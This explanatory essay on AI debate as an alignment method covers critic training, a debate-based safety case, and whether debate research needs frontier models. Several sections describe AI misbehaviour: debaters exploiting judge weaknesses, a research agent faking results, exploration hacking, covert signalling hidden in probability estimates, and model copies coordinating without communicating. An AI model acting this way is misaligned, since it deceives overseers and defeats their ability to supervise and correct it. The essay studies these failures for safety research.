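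The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, so they consider training the two together essential. Arcadia Alignment found an untrained critic sufficient, but it used best-of-N sampling, which treats each problem separately. During training, a trick that fools the judge on every problem can spread from one problem to the next, and best-of-N sampling can't reproduce that.

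Such tricks seem to spread easily from one problem to another. When the Google DeepMind researchers trained the model on only a fifth of their problems, it exploited the judge sooner. Its gains in reward also carried over to new problems better when it learned from the judge than when it learned from correct answers. The researchers suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. An untrained critic may be good enough until the proposer finds such a weakness. Arcadia Alignment notes that its own experiments may have put too little pressure on the proposer for a stronger critic to be useful.

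Elasky and colleagues had found that prompted debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The training results show that this advantage can disappear if it is easier for the critic to exploit the judge than to report real errors.

### What a safety case would need

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that a system will be safe where it is going to be used. In the full paper on the debate safety case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The developer trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

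1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither player could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The share stays small after deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The mathematics experiment offers some evidence on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through strategies that each beat the last but lost to an older one.

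This suggests that training had settled, but not that it had found the best possible play. Alice's accuracy levelled off below the 77.3% the same model reached when trained on correct answers, so the model could have learned to give better answers. The researchers don't know why it stopped improving.

A more worrying reason for training to stall is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument so that people don't learn of it. This could look just like a model that has reached its limit. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable test for this a major gap in their argument. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't leaving weaknesses for him to ignore.

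The second claim depends on the debate rules and on the quality of human judgment. The third is needed because a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards. The proposed solution is to never stop training, so debates would assess every action the agent takes and the developer would regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. A separately trained checker would also debate the final paper several times, and the developer would use the paper only if it passed every time.

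The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one session and sabotage would require 30 bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 30 or more bad actions is less than one in a million, but at 3% it is about even. The estimate of the error rate therefore has to be accurate as well as low. The errors also might not be independent, since an agent that wanted to cause harm could save them for one session. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across sessions, but according to the sketch, copies of one model might still act together without communicating.

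For comparison, the model that Google DeepMind trained through debate still got about a quarter of its problems wrong. Most of these errors were presumably honest mistakes, but the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and assumes that every error could be as harmful as possible. This cautious assumption makes the required accuracy very high.

None of this works if a single bad action could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where it takes many errors to cause harm, and say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind more broadly, arguing that they mostly try to justify a system after it has been developed, while other safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life.

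### True arguments with a hidden aim

Even a debater that makes only true claims and leads the judge to the right verdict may still be pursuing another goal. Suppose the debate is about whether a drug is safe, and it is. Alice could show this with any of dozens of sound studies. If she cites only studies paid for by one company, all her claims are true, but the judge may form a better opinion of the company than the evidence supports.

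Holland, Zhu and Xue study this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). They use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice gives a probability at each step and Bob can challenge it. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities. The constant K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. If K equals 1, Alice loses a challenge only when the judge's estimate differs from hers by at least 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

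Alice can shift her figures slightly up or down within that margin to convey information about a question nobody asked. Each figure reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and Alice still wins. More computing power can widen the range of signals she can send without losing.

Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also look at several steps together and object if Alice's figures keep leaning the same way. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they analysed. It wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true studies to cite. Buhl and colleagues had also warned that an agent could gradually sabotage research with statements that were misleading but not technically false. Debating each of the agent's actions as well as its final paper might catch some of these statements, but they expect other methods may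 be needed for errors that look harmless individually.

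## Whether testing these methods requires frontier models

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues learned a good deal about how debate can go wrong by training a model, even though it was not Google's best. Anthropic had argued in 2023 that research on debate needs frontier models, meaning the most capable at the time, and gave this as one reason for a safety-minded company to build them.

### Amodei's argument

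In August 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei how Anthropic could afford to do safety research on frontier models. Amodei agreed that training one cost very roughly $100 million at the time, and Patel expected training runs of $10 billion within two or three years.

Amodei said that in 2018 he and his colleagues at OpenAI thought human feedback wouldn't be enough and that debate and amplification would go further. When researchers tried debate, he said, the models weren't good enough. Training through debate works only if a person can judge the debates, so the models have to argue coherently. He thought this took models "at or maybe even beyond on some topics the current frontier".

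Amodei said that inventing a method doesn't require frontier models, but that it is a very small part of the work. Researchers learn much more by trying the method, which gives them new ideas and shows them new ways it can fail. He thought this applied even to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That field had made a lot of progress without frontier models, but OpenAI had recently used a powerful model to help explain the workings of a weaker one.

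Anthropic had made a matching claim that March in "Core views on AI safety", which says that methods such as debate "can only work on large models". The document gives three other reasons for working at the frontier. The most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic concluded that the field needed an institution that could work with large models and also put safety first, and called this a major reason for its existence.

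### A fixed threshold or a moving frontier

The claim that testing debate requires frontier models could mean two things. One is that models need a fixed level of ability to debate well enough for a person to judge. Only frontier models were near that level in 2023, but cheaper models would reach it later. The other is that testing debate will keep requiring frontier models, because developers always want to know whether they can use debate to supervise their next model, and tests on older models can't settle that.

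Testing debate may require models above a fixed capability threshold, or it may always require models near the frontier. These possibilities were hard to tell apart in 2023, when only the newest models might have passed a fixed threshold. The difference matters to a company like Anthropic because debate would stop being a reason to build frontier models once ordinary models passed a fixed threshold, but not if the requirement rises with the frontier.

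Anthropic's sentence about debate mentions large models, which suggests that testing these methods requires models above a fixed threshold. Its point about how methods change as models grow suggests instead that testing requires whichever models are at the frontier at the time. Amodei's remark is compatible with both readings.

### Who did the work, and with what

| Date | Work | Who or what debated | Compared with the best models of the time |
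|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano's physics debates | People | No model |
| 2023–2026 | Proofs about debate protocols | Nobody | No model |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models | Strongest debaters at the frontier |
| 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Far behind |
| May 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Open-weight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mixed |
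| August 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Smaller and a generation older |

Researchers discovered obfuscated arguments, one of debate's most serious problems, by having people argue about physics. This supports Amodei's view that trying a method reveals unexpected failures, but the trial didn't need a model. The protocols that researchers designed in response rest on proofs, which don't need one either. However, human debates and proofs can't show what a model learns when it is rewarded for winning, so researchers eventually have to train one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of several of the theoretical papers, also worked on Google DeepMind's later training study.

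Amodei was right about the models of 2023. GPT-4 was a poor debater that year, but within months GPT-4-Turbo clearly helped human judges in hidden-text debates. For that kind of question, the capability needed for debate to help was close to the 2023 frontier.

About a year after the interview, Arnesen and colleagues also got useful debates from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, which anyone could download. Some of its skill came from a much stronger model, because its training included transcripts by GPT-4. Once those transcripts existed, though, the researchers could work with the small model.

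By 2026, researchers had a much wider choice of models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt, as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. Elasky and colleagues were a team of three, two at a small organisation called Palaestra Research and one independent. One of their open-weight critics clearly helped its judge with programming problems.

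Two other open-weight critics didn't help, so a single threshold for all debates is too simple. A critic needs a usable advantage over its particular judge, but it doesn't need to be a frontier model. Researchers can check for this advantage in any pair of models.

Researchers can also use a frontier model without building one. Elasky and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through commercial providers. Arcadia Alignment's longest debates cost about $14,000 in total, which is a lot for a small research group but far less than the $100 million that Amodei and Patel were discussing.

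Google DeepMind's study is a useful test of whether this research needs frontier models, because the company had stronger models than the debater it chose. Its researchers wanted a debater that was better than its judge but still had much to learn about the problems. The judge was a model that anyone could use. A big laboratory was important to the study mainly for other resources that outsiders would have struggled to match, including the company's own mathematics problems, its own reinforcement learning algorithm and enough computing power to adjust every parameter of a large model.

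### Why the need might still move

These studies show that researchers can learn whether debate works, and many of the ways it fails, without a frontier model, but the results may not hold for stronger models. Kenton and colleagues say one possible reason their judge stayed reliable for longer than the judge in Wells and colleagues' study is that they used more capable models. If that explains the difference, an experiment with a weak model can mislead researchers about how debate will go with a strong one.

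Ability may not be the explanation, though, because the problems also differed in difficulty. An experimenter with a weak model can choose harder problems, but finding problems hard enough for a strong model is more difficult. Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with checkable answers and found that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or unreliably marked. As models improve, fewer questions remain that are hard for the debaters and have answers the experimenter knows, so in this respect an older model is better for testing than a frontier one.

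A more serious reason for testing the newest models is that the gap between debaters and judge may change in kind as well as size. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. Humans and superhuman AI systems would have much less in common, so debates between those systems might mislead human judges in ways that tests with similar models would not reveal. Current frontier models can't reproduce that gap either, but they come closer than older ones, especially on subjects where they outperform human experts.

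How close to the frontier the tested models need to be depends on whether debate changes gradually or suddenly as models improve. In an online discussion of Anthropic's "Core views", an Anthropic employee said that even the abrupt changes they had seen between models of different sizes tended to happen over roughly tenfold increases in computing power. If debate follows that pattern, models slightly behind the frontier should show most of its problems. The employee was not confident in the pattern and did not rule out much more sudden changes.

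Researchers could test for such changes by running the same debate experiment on models of several sizes and looking for a trend. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, a forum post, argues that limits on computing power could make small models even more attractive once AI systems do much of the research. Suppose an AI researcher uses 1,000 runs of a large model to plan an experiment that takes a million runs of the same model. With ten times as much planning, it might find a way to do the experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power per run. The planning and the experiment would then each use as much computing power as 10,000 runs of the large model, so the whole project would need about a fiftieth as much as before. The post acknowledges that a small experiment won't always be as informative as a large one.

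Both meanings of Amodei's claim are therefore partly right, for different stages of the work. Many models are now capable enough for researchers to find out how debate fails and improve its rules. A developer would still need to test debate on each new generation of frontier models before relying on it to supervise them.

### The objection that this speeds up AI

If safety research requires frontier models, a safety-minded company has to compete to build them, and its efforts may bring dangerous models sooner. Debate could also add to the problem because it can make models more capable. Amodei described debate and amplification to Patel as both alignment methods and ways of training models. Google DeepMind's model got better at mathematics through debate, and other developers might adopt the method for that reason alone.

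Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off in "Core views". It said it must make every effort to stop safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with models far behind the frontier and dramatically slow their work. It added that an organisation needs practice at putting new safety research into real systems quickly. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when it was less far ahead of publicly available models.

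Some readers in the online discussion were not persuaded. One thought OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress by racing each other, though others gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Another drew the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's premise, arguing that if larger models keep surprising their developers, developers should stop scaling and first work out how GPT-4's abilities emerged from GPT-3's. In 2026, someone called this a missed opportunity, because the improvements between newer generations are vaguer and harder to measure.

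Amodei told Patel that Anthropic could fall back on less advanced models if staying at the frontier became too expensive, but he doubted it would learn enough from them, or learn quickly enough. He thought the trade-offs of staying at the frontier were better than they looked because of what he called a "Race to the Top", and he hoped to make other organisations more like Anthropic. He said growing danger might lead companies or governments to slow down, and that Anthropic would support this.

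Later events made the drawbacks of staying at the frontier clearer. In 2023, Anthropic promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the company later dropped that commitment and promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (reported in Fortune, 2026).

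In a June report, Anthropic also urged the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Amodei published an essay in September that called for slower improvement but not a halt to training, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Amodei had hoped for a similar outcome in 2023.

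Critics reply that Anthropic helped to create the race it now wants to slow. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, argues in an open letter that the company's belief that only it can be trusted to lead has accelerated the race and made it harder for laboratories to cooperate (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is less sure what a company should do when others are racing too, but argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence must do everything possible to change those circumstances.

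Much of this dispute depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped building frontier models, which experiments on debate can't determine. If other companies would build equally capable models just as soon, stopping would set safety research back considerably and delay little. But if Anthropic's presence makes the others move faster, its research has to be valuable enough to make up for the lost time.

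One part of Anthropic's case is now weaker. In 2023, the claim that debate works only on large models was a good reason to want access to frontier models. It no longer is, because researchers can now download or rent models that debate well enough to study. Debate still needs to be tested on each new generation of models, but only because somebody is building that generation, so this is a much weaker reason to build a new model than to test one that is coming anyway.

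### What only a frontier developer can test

Outside researchers can prompt a frontier model, but they generally can't retrain all of its parameters, so only its developer can see what the model learns when rewarded for winning debates. This matters because a stronger model may find weaknesses in the judge that a weaker one would miss.

The developer can also run this test before release, with its previous model as the judge. If companies end up supervising new models this way, the judge and debaters in Google DeepMind's study were realistically similar. A developer could include tasks it wants the new model to do in the test, such as long research projects, and check whether debate training makes the model more or less deceptive in other settings. Other researchers can study these questions on older models, but they need access to the new model to answer them for that model.

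Only frontier developers can also properly measure how much debate would reduce a frontier model's performance or increase its memory use. Kenton and colleagues note that when one model both solves problems and criticises solutions, learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve. Using a separate model for each role would avoid this but double the memory required. For a very large model, these drawbacks could decide whether a company uses debate at all.

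Outside researchers could help test debate if a developer gave them access to its models. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in "Core views", where it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' abilities and safety. The developer doesn't need to be ahead of its competitors, since any company with a new frontier model could train it to debate. The studies by Google DeepMind and by Wells and colleagues used weaker models, so they don't show how a frontier model would behave if it were trained to win debates.
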